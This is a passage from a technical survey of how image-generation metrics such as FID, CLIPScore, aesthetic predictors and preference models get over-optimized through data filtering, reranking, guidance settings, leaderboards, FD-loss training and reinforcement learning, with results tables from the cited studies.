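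In adversarial Goodhart, someone else knows the metric and acts on it. The developer of an image generator might learn that a benchmark's judge scores glossy portraits highly and tune the generator to produce them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the metric secret, at least from ordinary adversaries. But outsiders can't easily check a secret metric, and most image metrics are public.

### Checkpoints and settings

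In an ordinary project, a team might save 30 checkpoints and test each at ten guidance scales, which gives it 300 scores to choose from. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so picking the best score involves less selection than picking the best of 300 independent draws, but probably much more than the team realizes when it reports one number.

Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the luck from particular prompts and random seeds, but not the metric's biases. If a preference model overrates saturated pictures, it will overrate them on the new prompts too, and the inflated score will look reproducible.

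### Filters on training data

A filter applies the same criterion to billions of images. LAION-5B kept English image-text pairs only if their CLIP cosine similarity was at least 0.28, and used a threshold of 0.26 for other languages. The first Stable Diffusion then used an aesthetic score cut-off of 5, which left roughly a quarter of the English-captioned images.

A threshold can turn a moderate bias into a large one. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photographs and abstract paintings, all equally good, but the paintings score one standard deviation lower on average. A threshold that keeps 25% of the photographs keeps only 4.7% of the paintings, so paintings fall from 50% of the collection to 16%. If the developer raises the threshold until only 1% of the photographs remain, the paintings' share falls to 4%.

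The LAION predictor has this kind of bias. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, the median Abstract Expressionist work scored just under 5, so a cut-off of 5 would remove at least half of such works. The stricter subsets that developers use for fine-tuning are even more skewed.

The CLIP threshold has a less visible effect, because it removes mismatched pairs but also some matching pairs that CLIP fails to recognize. A photograph with a wry or indirect caption may fall below 0.28 even though a person would see the connection at once. In Hessel and colleagues' tests, CLIP scored playful captions lower than plain ones, so the filter has probably made playful language rarer in the training data.

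### Best-of-n reranking

Selection can continue after training. In best-of-n reranking, a program generates $n$ images for a prompt from different random noise and shows the user only the one with the highest score. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tried this with FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, with a budget of about 96 candidates per prompt. They selected images by one of three scores, or by the average of an image's ranks on all three, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the selected images from 0 to 100.

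| Selected by | LAION aesthetics | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION aesthetics | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by aesthetics lowered CLIPScore, and selecting by CLIPScore lowered aesthetics. Each score also rose most when it did the selecting, as the arithmetic predicts. Yet Gemini's grade improved in every row, so even the narrow metrics seem to have picked better images overall. The losses are small because reranking leaves the generator unchanged and can only choose among pictures it would have drawn anyway. (Gemini is a model as well, and may share some of the metrics' tastes.)

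The choice of score mattered more on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the right colours, textures and positions. Selecting by aesthetics lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

Ma and colleagues use the term verifier hacking for selection that overfits to the scorer's biases. In their clearest case, on ImageNet, they kept the images that a classifier matched most confidently to the requested class. The Inception Score rose, but the images became much less varied.

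Computing time influences which score developers use. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) selected the best of 195 images per prompt and found the least hacking on compositional prompts with ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model. Scoring all the images for one prompt takes about five seconds with ImageReward, at 25 milliseconds per image, and about a minute and a half with LLaVA-OneVision, at 500 milliseconds per image.

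A more capable judge can also fail to separate the candidates. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand et al., 2026) used a vision-language model to score drafts from 1 to 10. On more than 80% of prompts, several drafts tied for the top score, and on roughly 30% at least 20 did, so the final choice was close to random. The researchers added head-to-head comparisons to separate the leading drafts. They evaluated the results with different metrics from the one used for selection, because using the same model for both risks overfitting to it.

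### Published methods and the guidance scale

Selection also happens across a research field. Many groups try ideas, the ideas that beat a baseline are more likely to be published, and other groups build on those. If a common metric has a flaw, methods that happen to exploit it will be overrepresented in the literature, even if every researcher acts in good faith.

*Guidance Matters* examines methods claimed to improve on ordinary guidance, which are a likely case of this. HPS v2's higher scores for the deteriorating astronaut pictures at a guidance scale of 20 were part of a wider pattern. Over a larger set of prompts, HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIPScore all gave higher scores to images made at high guidance scales, while PickScore and the LAION aesthetics predictor did not.

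Part of the reason is that strong guidance saturates an image's colours. To test saturation separately, the researchers adjusted it in 20 real photographs from COCO. HPS v2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20, and so did ImageReward scores. The content of the photographs hadn't changed, so better agreement with the prompt can't explain the higher scores.

A new method can therefore raise its scores just by strengthening guidance under another name. To detect this, the researchers split a method's noise estimate $\tilde{\epsilon}^{*}$ into parts:

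$$\tilde{\epsilon}^{*} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega^{e}(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}) + \epsilon^{\perp}$$

The effective guidance scale $\omega^{e}$ measures how far the method moves the estimate in the direction of ordinary guidance, and $\epsilon^{\perp}$ is the part of the movement perpendicular to that direction. In two dimensions, suppose ordinary guidance at scale 1 moves the estimate by (1, 0) and the new method moves it by (8, 3). The effective scale is 8, and only the remaining (0, 3) couldn't have come from a higher guidance scale.

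The researchers averaged $\omega^{e}$ over the sampling steps, then compared each method with ordinary guidance twice, once at the default scale of 5.5 and once at the method's own effective scale. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL on 3,200 prompts. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the method's image scored higher than the one from ordinary guidance, and the last two columns average it over HPS v2, ImageReward, LAION aesthetics, PickScore and CLIPScore.

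| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2, default | HPS v2, matched | Average, default | Average, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
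| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

At the default scale, six of the eight methods won more than half of the comparisons on average. At matched scales, four did, and only Z-Sampling had a clear lead. Matching the scales changes the results most for methods with a high effective scale. PAG, whose effective scale is close to the default, dropped only three points on HPS v2, whereas Z-Sampling dropped about 20.

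The researchers invented TDG (Transcendent Diffusion Guidance) to show how easily a method can exploit the flaw. TDG replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens with blanks, makes an extra noise estimate from the altered prompt, and combines it with the usual formula. They chose its settings by a grid search for the highest HPS v2 win rate. TDG beat ordinary guidance on 67% of prompts at the default scale, which would look respectable in a paper, but on only 47% at the matched scale.

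APG shows the opposite problem. It was designed to prevent oversaturation, and it won only 18% of comparisons on HPS v2 but 51% on LAION aesthetics, which doesn't favour high guidance scales. A team that selected methods by HPS v2 would have rejected APG, possibly because it corrects a fault that raises HPS v2 scores.

The study has weaker evidence about image quality than about scores. For quality, it relies on example pictures and other automatic metrics, with no human ratings to show where higher guidance stops helping. On 30,000 COCO prompts, Z-Sampling raised HPS v2 from 28.73 to 29.56 while FID worsened from 13.56 to 17.32. However, FID also worsens when images become less varied, so the individual images may not have been worse.

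Some of the benefit of stronger guidance is real. With ordinary guidance, raising the scale from 5.5 to 14.1 increased the GenEval score from 55.8% to 59.6%. On OneIG-Bench, raising the scale from 5.5 to 10 improved alignment from 0.564 to 0.594 but reduced diversity from 0.440 to 0.404. The default of 5.5 may be too low for some purposes. But a comparison at the default scale can't show whether a new method does more than turning up the guidance on an old one would, and this alone made most of these methods look better than they were.

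### Leaderboards as targets

Public leaderboards such as Arena rank models by human votes, which avoids the errors of automatic judges but not the voters' own biases. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings from their study of faces to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors. One supplied real photographs of less attractive people, and the other supplied AI-generated faces that participants had rated as more attractive (67.9 against 34.1 out of 100).

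After 10,000 simulated runs, the AI faces led by about 124 Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a lead of $d$ points implies a win probability of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so 124 points corresponds to winning 67% of votes. When the researchers instead paired more attractive photographs with less attractive AI faces, the photographs led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller in that comparison (63.5 against 53.7), so the two results don't cleanly separate the effect of attractiveness from that of image source. The simulation covers only faces and 47 participants, and most requests on a real leaderboard aren't for portraits. Still, leading models are often only a few points apart, so a much weaker bias of this kind could change their order.

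A developer can also benefit from selection before a model appears on a leaderboard. Suppose the developer privately tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated version will appear about 15 points better than it is, and the developer can release that one.

Leaderboards affect what developers build as well as what they release. Mannering and colleagues report that organizations often cite these rankings to show that their models are state of the art, and that most open-weight image models on Arena have had some training on human preferences.

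Model makers also write their own benchmarks. Li and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that the common prompt-following tests no longer separate strong models, and they offer their judge model as a "trustworthy optimization signal" for developing new models. Their company's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came fifth of 18, so the benchmark doesn't obviously favor its makers. But the judge's agreement with experts was measured on models that nobody had yet tuned to raise their scores from it. Once developers select models on those scores, someone will need to check the agreement again.

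Other developers, such as the Nucleus-Image team, compete on the average score of OneIG-Bench, which gives them no incentive to reduce bias or toxicity.

### Progress that shared metrics made visible

Selection on imperfect metrics has also accompanied large, real improvements. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best GenEval score rose from 0.61 when the benchmark appeared in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. In Kamath and colleagues' study, human judgments showed an even larger improvement from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than GenEval scores did. Without a shared set of prompts, each developer could have chosen its own examples, and outsiders would have found it much harder to tell whether a new model followed instructions better than the last.

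A new test offers a further check, since developers can't have selected existing models by their scores on it. *GenOlympiad* has 801 difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Its program has a vision-language model mark the relevant objects in the image, then counts or measures them with ordinary code. On 365 questions, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 95.3% of the time. OpenAI's successive models improved with each release:

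| Model | Partial credit | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 23.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 29.6 | 14.9 |

Scores on *GenOlympiad* also correlate strongly with three leaderboards based on human votes. Such agreement would be hard to explain if developers had only been exploiting flaws in the older metrics. Nano Banana Pro is an exception. It has the highest *GenOlympiad* score of any dedicated image model but ranks near the middle of all three leaderboards. Voters may care more about how a picture looks than about exact counts.

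The evidence is less clear for open-weight models. Participants in Kamath and colleagues' study placed Qwen-Image well ahead of FLUX.1-dev on GenEval's prompts. On *GenOlympiad*, with partial credit, Qwen-Image scores 5.7 and FLUX.1-dev scores 7.7. Both scores are close to zero, so the difference may mean little, but Qwen-Image's large lead on simple prompts did not carry over to hard ones. Hu, Bell and Zheng suspect that developers of open-weight models haven't trained them on tasks this difficult.

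## Training a generator on Fréchet distance

Every term in the FID formula is differentiable, so in principle FID could have been used as a training loss from the start. But a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step typically handles between 64 and about 1,000. Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step is beyond most research budgets.

### An early attempt with small batches

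Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, estimated FID from 128 generated images per training step. They also sped up the matrix square root computation, which cut the time for each estimate from 12 seconds to 0.23. When they added this rough estimate to the ordinary loss of SNGAN, a GAN that generates small images of objects and animals, the model's FID fell from 21.8 to 11.5.

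They then trained another GAN, BigGAN, on FID alone and saw individual pictures change. A headless dog gained a head and a bird without a beak gained something like a beak, but some dogs ended up with two heads.

The formula suggests why. With a single feature and $N$ generated images, reducing the distance pushes the feature value $f_i$ of image $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{2}{N}\left[(\mu_r - \mu_g) + \frac{\sigma_r - \sigma_g}{\sigma_g}\,(f_i - \mu_g)\right]$$

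The first term moves every image in the same direction, and the second spreads the images out if they vary too little. For example, suppose the feature counts heads, and the generated images have too few on average but the right spread. The second term is then zero, and the first pushes every image equally towards more heads, even an image of one dog that already has a head.

SNGAN had kept its discriminator, the network that distinguishes generated images from real ones. When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed it early in training and continued with FID alone, unrealistic artifacts appeared. They suspected that the discriminator had been penalizing faults that FID missed. They also recommended that researchers label any model trained on FID, since comparing its FID with other models' would be unfair.

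### FD-loss

In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues made training on Fréchet distance work at scale in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. Their method, FD-loss, estimates the distance from a large number of images but calculates gradients through only a few of them. They use it to fine-tune a generator that has already finished ordinary training.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once. Training needs no further access to the real images.
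2. Generate 50,000 images with the starting model and keep their features in a queue.
3. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images, add their features to the queue and drop the oldest 1,024.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the queue's statistics and the real ones.
5. Calculate how the generator's parameters affect this distance through the new batch only, treating the older features as fixed numbers. Adjust the parameters to reduce the distance, then return to step 3.

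A second version replaces the queue with running averages:

$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta\,\mu_g + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}} \qquad M_g \leftarrow \beta\,M_g + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}} \qquad \Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^{\top}$$

$M$ is the average outer product of each feature vector with itself, which is used to compute the covariance. At the best setting, $\beta = 0.999$, the newest batch contributes a thousandth of the estimate, and the contribution of older batches shrinks gradually.

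The stored features come from earlier versions of the generator, so a longer queue gives a less noisy but more outdated estimate. Yang and colleagues tested this on pMF-B, a generator that makes an ImageNet picture in one pass through its network. Its FID was 3.31 at the start. Training on the current batch alone worsened FID to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 improved it to 0.89, a queue of 500,000 to 1.22, and the running average to 0.81.

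FD-loss can also turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT-L, a diffusion model, normally runs its network up to 200 times per image and has an FID of 2.59. With a single run it produces almost nothing recognizable (FID 292). After training with FD-loss, a single run gives an FID of 0.77.

### Generators that beat real photographs

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against its training set. pMF-B's images have an FID of 0.81, so by this measure they are more realistic than real photographs. Several generators had already scored below 1.68 without using FID as a loss.

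Human judgments of these generators differ from FID. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 participants, who compared pairs of nine-image grids and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity. Participants preferred the trained models to the original ones in all three generator families tested. But when one grid contained real photographs, they chose the photographs more often, even against the best generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

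The generator can get a better FID than the validation photographs because training moved its mean and covariance towards those of the training set, whereas the photographs are another sample of real images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes this kind of apparent contradiction to reading the distance as a measure of each image's quality.

The choice of encoder also affected the pictures. Yang and colleagues retrained pMF-B with features from SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, learned from images and text. FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71, yet the objects in the sample pictures had better structure than those from the model with an FID of 0.81. Choosing between these two models by FID would have meant picking the wrong one. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than for the others because the voting study covered only models trained on several encoders at once.

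### FDr, a ratio averaged over encoders

Distances from different encoders have very different scales. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each by the distance for real validation photographs:

$$\text{FDr}_{\phi} = \frac{\text{FD}_{\phi}(\text{generated images},\ \text{training set})}{\text{FD}_{\phi}(\text{validation photographs},\ \text{training set})}$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and lower is better. An FID of 0.81 becomes 0.81/1.68 = 0.48. FDr⁶ is the average over six encoders: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. The table shows pMF-B after training on different encoders.

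| Encoder used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on three encoders together kept FID low and gave the best FDr⁶, so Yang and colleagues made this combination their default.

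The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues trained JiT-H, the largest JiT model, on Inception features, its FID fell from 1.97 to 0.72 while its FDr⁶ rose from 7.66 to 10.18. The ratios for the separate encoders show on which ones the model got worse.

| Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.52 | 1.92 |
| DINOv2 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
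| MAE | 5.65 | 13.21 |
| SigLIP 2 | 11.91 | 20.70 |
| CLIP | 20.40 | 19.44 |
| Average (FDr⁶) | 7.66 | 10.18 |

Some of the deterioration probably comes from cutting the number of network runs per image from up to 200 in the original JiT-H to one in the trained version. All three sizes of JiT showed the same pattern, whereas Inception training at the standard settings improved both metrics on all six generators that already needed only one run. Inception features seem good enough to improve a working one-step generator, but not to guide the harder conversion from many steps to one.

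FDr⁶ also has weaknesses. SigLIP 2 and CLIP account for about two-thirds of the total in both columns, so the average mostly reflects two encoders with similar training. The average also includes encoders that FD-loss uses in training by default. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) therefore also reports an average over only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which its method doesn't use in training.

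### Fréchet hacking

Yang and colleagues deliberately over-optimized Inception-based scores by training pMF-B at 100 times the usual learning rate. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID of 2.09 was still better than the starting model's. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this failure Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD*. The distance used in training keeps improving while the pictures, or distances computed with other encoders, stagnate or get worse. In their simplest demonstration, they left pMF-B unchanged and added one noise pattern, learned only to lower FID, to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

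The same thing happened more gradually in ordinary training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%, so a developer who tracked only FID would have seen steady progress.

People preferred generators trained with FD-loss to the originals, so lowering the distance improved the images up to a point. The training also lowered FID enough to reveal faults that FID doesn't measure.

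### An encoder that keeps learning

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoders being frozen. If a frozen encoder is insensitive to some fault, the generator can keep that fault throughout training without any penalty. Their remedy, Adversarial Fréchet Distance (AdvFD), adds an encoder that continues to learn, and alternates between two kinds of update:

- The generator changes to reduce its distance from real images, as measured by the three frozen encoders and the learning one.
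- The learning encoder changes to increase the distance it measures between real and generated images, which makes it more sensitive to the remaining differences.

This resembles a GAN, except that the second network supplies features for the Fréchet formula instead of scoring each image. It also fits the earlier observation that SNGAN's artifacts appeared once the discriminator was removed.

The learning encoder has an easy way to cheat. Multiplying all its features by 10 makes the distance 100 times larger without revealing anything new about the images. AdvFD prevents this by whitening the features, using the mean and covariance of the real ones:

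$$\bar{\psi}(x) = (\psi(x) - \mu_r)\,\Sigma_r^{-1/2}$$

With one feature, whitening means subtracting the real mean and dividing by the real standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The distance is then $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Scaling everything by 10 raises it to $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$, but dividing by the new real standard deviation of 10 brings it back to 2. Without whitening, the generator's FID worsened to 10.69.

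The table compares AdvFD with FD-loss trained on the same three frozen encoders. The last column averages the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used in training.

| Generator | Method | FID | FDr⁶ | Unused encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B | AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | FD-loss | 0.77 | 3.24 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L | AdvFD | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.20 |
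| JiT-H | FD-loss | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H | AdvFD | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H | AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

On encoders not used in training, JiT improves by 29% to 41% but pMF-H by only 7%, perhaps because pMF already generated images in one run and had fewer faults to correct.

Two controls on JiT-B support Gao and colleagues' explanation. Adding the same extra encoder but freezing it worsened FID to 1.62. Giving plain FD-loss as much computing time as AdvFD worsened FID to 1.71, so the gain didn't come from longer training. However, Gao and colleagues judged the pictures from examples and Fréchet-type scores, without a vote like the one on FD-loss. The encoders left out of training are a useful check, but they may share blind spots with the ones used in it.

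A better frozen encoder doesn't solve the problem either. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to match DINOv2 features alone, using MMD instead of the Fréchet formula. The DINOv2 distance fell to 1.01 times that of real photographs. A generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a generated typewriter still had an implausible key layout.

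Feng and colleagues instead train on ten frozen encoders and give more weight to those whose features still separate the generated images widely from real ones. Applied to a pMF-H model already trained with FD-loss, this method reduced the average ratio over 14 encoders from 2.05 to 1.30, and over the four not used in training from 1.98 to 1.54. These ratios use a distance based on sorted projections, as MIND does. PickScore rated the new images above the starting model's in 71.2% of pairs. It also rated them above real photographs for 63.6% of classes, which may reflect PickScore's biases as much as the quality of the images.

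### A test on medical scans

The most direct evidence that FD-loss can improve more than image scores comes from medicine. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline tumours using synthetic scans, then tested them on real patients' scans. They measured how well the networks' outlines overlapped with the correct ones using the Dice score, which ranges from 0 to 100.

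Training an ordinary generator with FD-loss raised the tumour score obtained with its scans from 46.9 to 52.3 on one set of liver scans and from 60.9 to 64.5 on a second. The gains on brain scans were only one or two points, and simple transformations of the real scans, such as rotation and rescaling, did slightly better.

The encoder mattered more than the loss. With Inception features, FD-loss lowered the first liver score to 44.5, while an encoder trained on abdominal CT scans gave the 52.3. Marshall and colleagues appear to have picked the best encoder for each dataset from the same test results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated.

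### Evidence from text prompts

Nearly all the other evidence comes from ImageNet, where the generator receives one of 1,000 class labels instead of a sentence. Gao and colleagues tested AdvFD only on ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels and acknowledge that its value for text prompts is unknown.

Yang and colleagues applied FD-loss to a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and reduced the number of network runs per image from 56 to one. They published sample pictures but no scores. The pictures kept recognizable content from the prompts, and their style followed the reference set. A set of three million web photographs gave a photographic look, while a set of 60,000 GPT-4o images gave a stylized, illustrated one.

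*Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on prompt-following. The table gives GenEval scores for three original generators, one-step versions trained with FD-loss, and one-step versions trained with the paper's own method, which takes the prompt into account.

| Generator | Original | FD-loss | Prompt-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelGen | 0.794 | 0.650 | 0.760 |
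| FLUX.2 klein Base | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.833 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.846 |

FD-loss lowered the scores of the first two generators, which originally ran their networks 100 times per image. It made little difference to the third, which needed only four runs. PixelGen's score for drawing single objects barely changed (0.994 to 0.984), but its score for giving two objects the right colours dropped from 0.698 to 0.415. Using fewer steps probably explains part of this drop. FD-loss also doesn't penalise such errors directly because, like FID, it doesn't take into account which prompt produced which image.

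Liu and colleagues' method trains auxiliary networks to predict the mean and covariance of the features for each prompt, so the generator has to match statistics specific to that prompt. On FLUX.2 klein Base, the method scored 0.749 without the prompts and 0.833 with them, so the prompts account for most of the improvement. PickScore didn't improve for any of the three generators, though it stayed level for FLUX.2 klein.

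Feng and colleagues instead add the prompt by attaching the caption's embedding to the image's features before comparing the sets. For a one-step version of FLUX.2 klein, this raised GenEval from 0.801 without captions to 0.826. The original model scored 0.794, and its PickScore was also slightly lower. But they built the reference set from the original model's own pictures, choosing some because PickScore ranked them highly and others because a detector confirmed that they met GenEval's requirements. Both metrics therefore shaped the training target, so they are poor evidence that the new model is better than the original. The comparison with and without captions is more informative, provided both versions used the same reference set.

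## Training on faithfulness, aesthetic and preference scores

HPS, TIFA and the LAION aesthetics predictor rate one image at a time, so a developer can use them to reward or penalize a generator for individual pictures. The usual method starts from a finished generator and adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\right)$$

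The first term is the average reward $r$ for an image $x$ made from the prompt $c$. The second is a penalty, weighted by the constant $\beta$, for moving the new generator $p_\theta$ away from the original $p_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two generators give every image the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues give the same objective for language models trained on human feedback.

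With unlimited training, the best solution multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model generates a certain glitchy image once in a million tries, and the reward for it is 1 point higher than for any other image. The trained model would generate it about 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. Best-of-n reranking with 100 candidates would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the image, so training can exploit flaws in a score that selection would almost never reach.

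### Back-propagation and reinforcement learning

If the score comes from a neural network, the training algorithm can calculate how each of the generator's parameters affects the score and adjust them directly. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, and DRaFT both work this way. Tracing the effect through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so one version of DRaFT traces it only through the last few steps. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it through the last two.

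Back-propagation can't use a score that counts detected objects or checks answers as right or wrong, because such scores aren't differentiable. Reinforcement learning can, as Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, showed with a method called DDPO. Their sampler adds a little random noise at each denoising step, so the network gives a probability for every possible next step. DDPO changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

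$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the partly denoised image at step $t$ and $x_0$ is the finished one. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ points towards making a step more likely, and DDPO follows it more strongly if the finished image earned a high reward. In one experiment, the reward was file size after JPEG compression. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to remove backgrounds when Black and colleagues rewarded small files and to add fine noise when they rewarded large ones.

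They also trained the model to score higher on the LAION aesthetics predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The model's images changed from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings, although no prompt had asked for a drawing.

For a third reward, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The images became much more faithful to their prompts. The original model had never produced a dolphin riding a bike, and it improved on that prompt only because it learned from easier ones. But nearly all the images became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may mostly show such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the change in style partly exploited the reward.

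Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, extended reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, relatives of diffusion models that normally use no randomness after the initial noise. They added noise to each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Their method generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

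$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four images get rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their values of $A$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first image more likely and the last one less likely.

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every denoising step the same credit for the final image. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that this encourages reward hacking, because the early steps are mostly noise and the late ones can only exaggerate details. They apply the preference reward only to the middle steps and report more varied images than other methods at the same aesthetic score.

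### From faithfulness metric to reward

*DreamSync* (2023) turned question-based evaluation into a training signal without reinforcement learning. For each of 28,250 prompts, the generator made eight images. A VQA model answered TIFA-style questions about them, and a second model scored their aesthetics. The researchers discarded images that fell below a threshold on either score, kept the remaining image with the highest aesthetic score for each prompt, and fine-tuned the generator on these images. They repeated the process three times.

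Stable Diffusion XL's TIFA score rose from 83.5 to 85.2, and its aesthetic score from 60.9 to 64.3. Its score on the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) questions rose from 83.4 to 86.3, which is better evidence, because DSG used a different VQA model from the one that filtered the training images. Human raters also found improvements in every category of question.

The gains were smaller for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where DSG rose from 72.0 to 73.2. In the same comparison, DDPO and a similar method called DPOK lowered the score to about 70. *DreamSync* can only train the generator on its own successful images, so it helps little with prompts on which all eight attempts fail.

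Liu and colleagues got a much larger gain by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's object detector. They replaced its pass-or-fail scoring with partial credit. For counting, the reward was $1 - |N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}| / N_{\text{asked}}$, so an image with two dogs earned 0.67 if the prompt asked for three. The model's overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Its score on the relative position task rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

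The training prompts used GenEval's templates but excluded its test prompts. Much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar cases:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object types absent from training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Spatial relations on T2I-CompBench++ | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Textures on T2I-CompBench++ | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The model therefore did get better at counting and placing objects. Some of its 0.95 score probably comes from drawing objects in a way the detector recognizes. The detector had rejected many of Qwen-Image's pictures that people judged correct, and a model that scores 0.95 can have few such rejections.

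### What the KL penalty prevents

Liu and colleagues trained with and without the KL penalty on three rewards: GenEval, the accuracy of text rendered in images, and the preference model PickScore. They then measured general quality on DrawBench prompts using ImageReward and DeQA, which rates image quality.

| Reward | KL penalty | Trained score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
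| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
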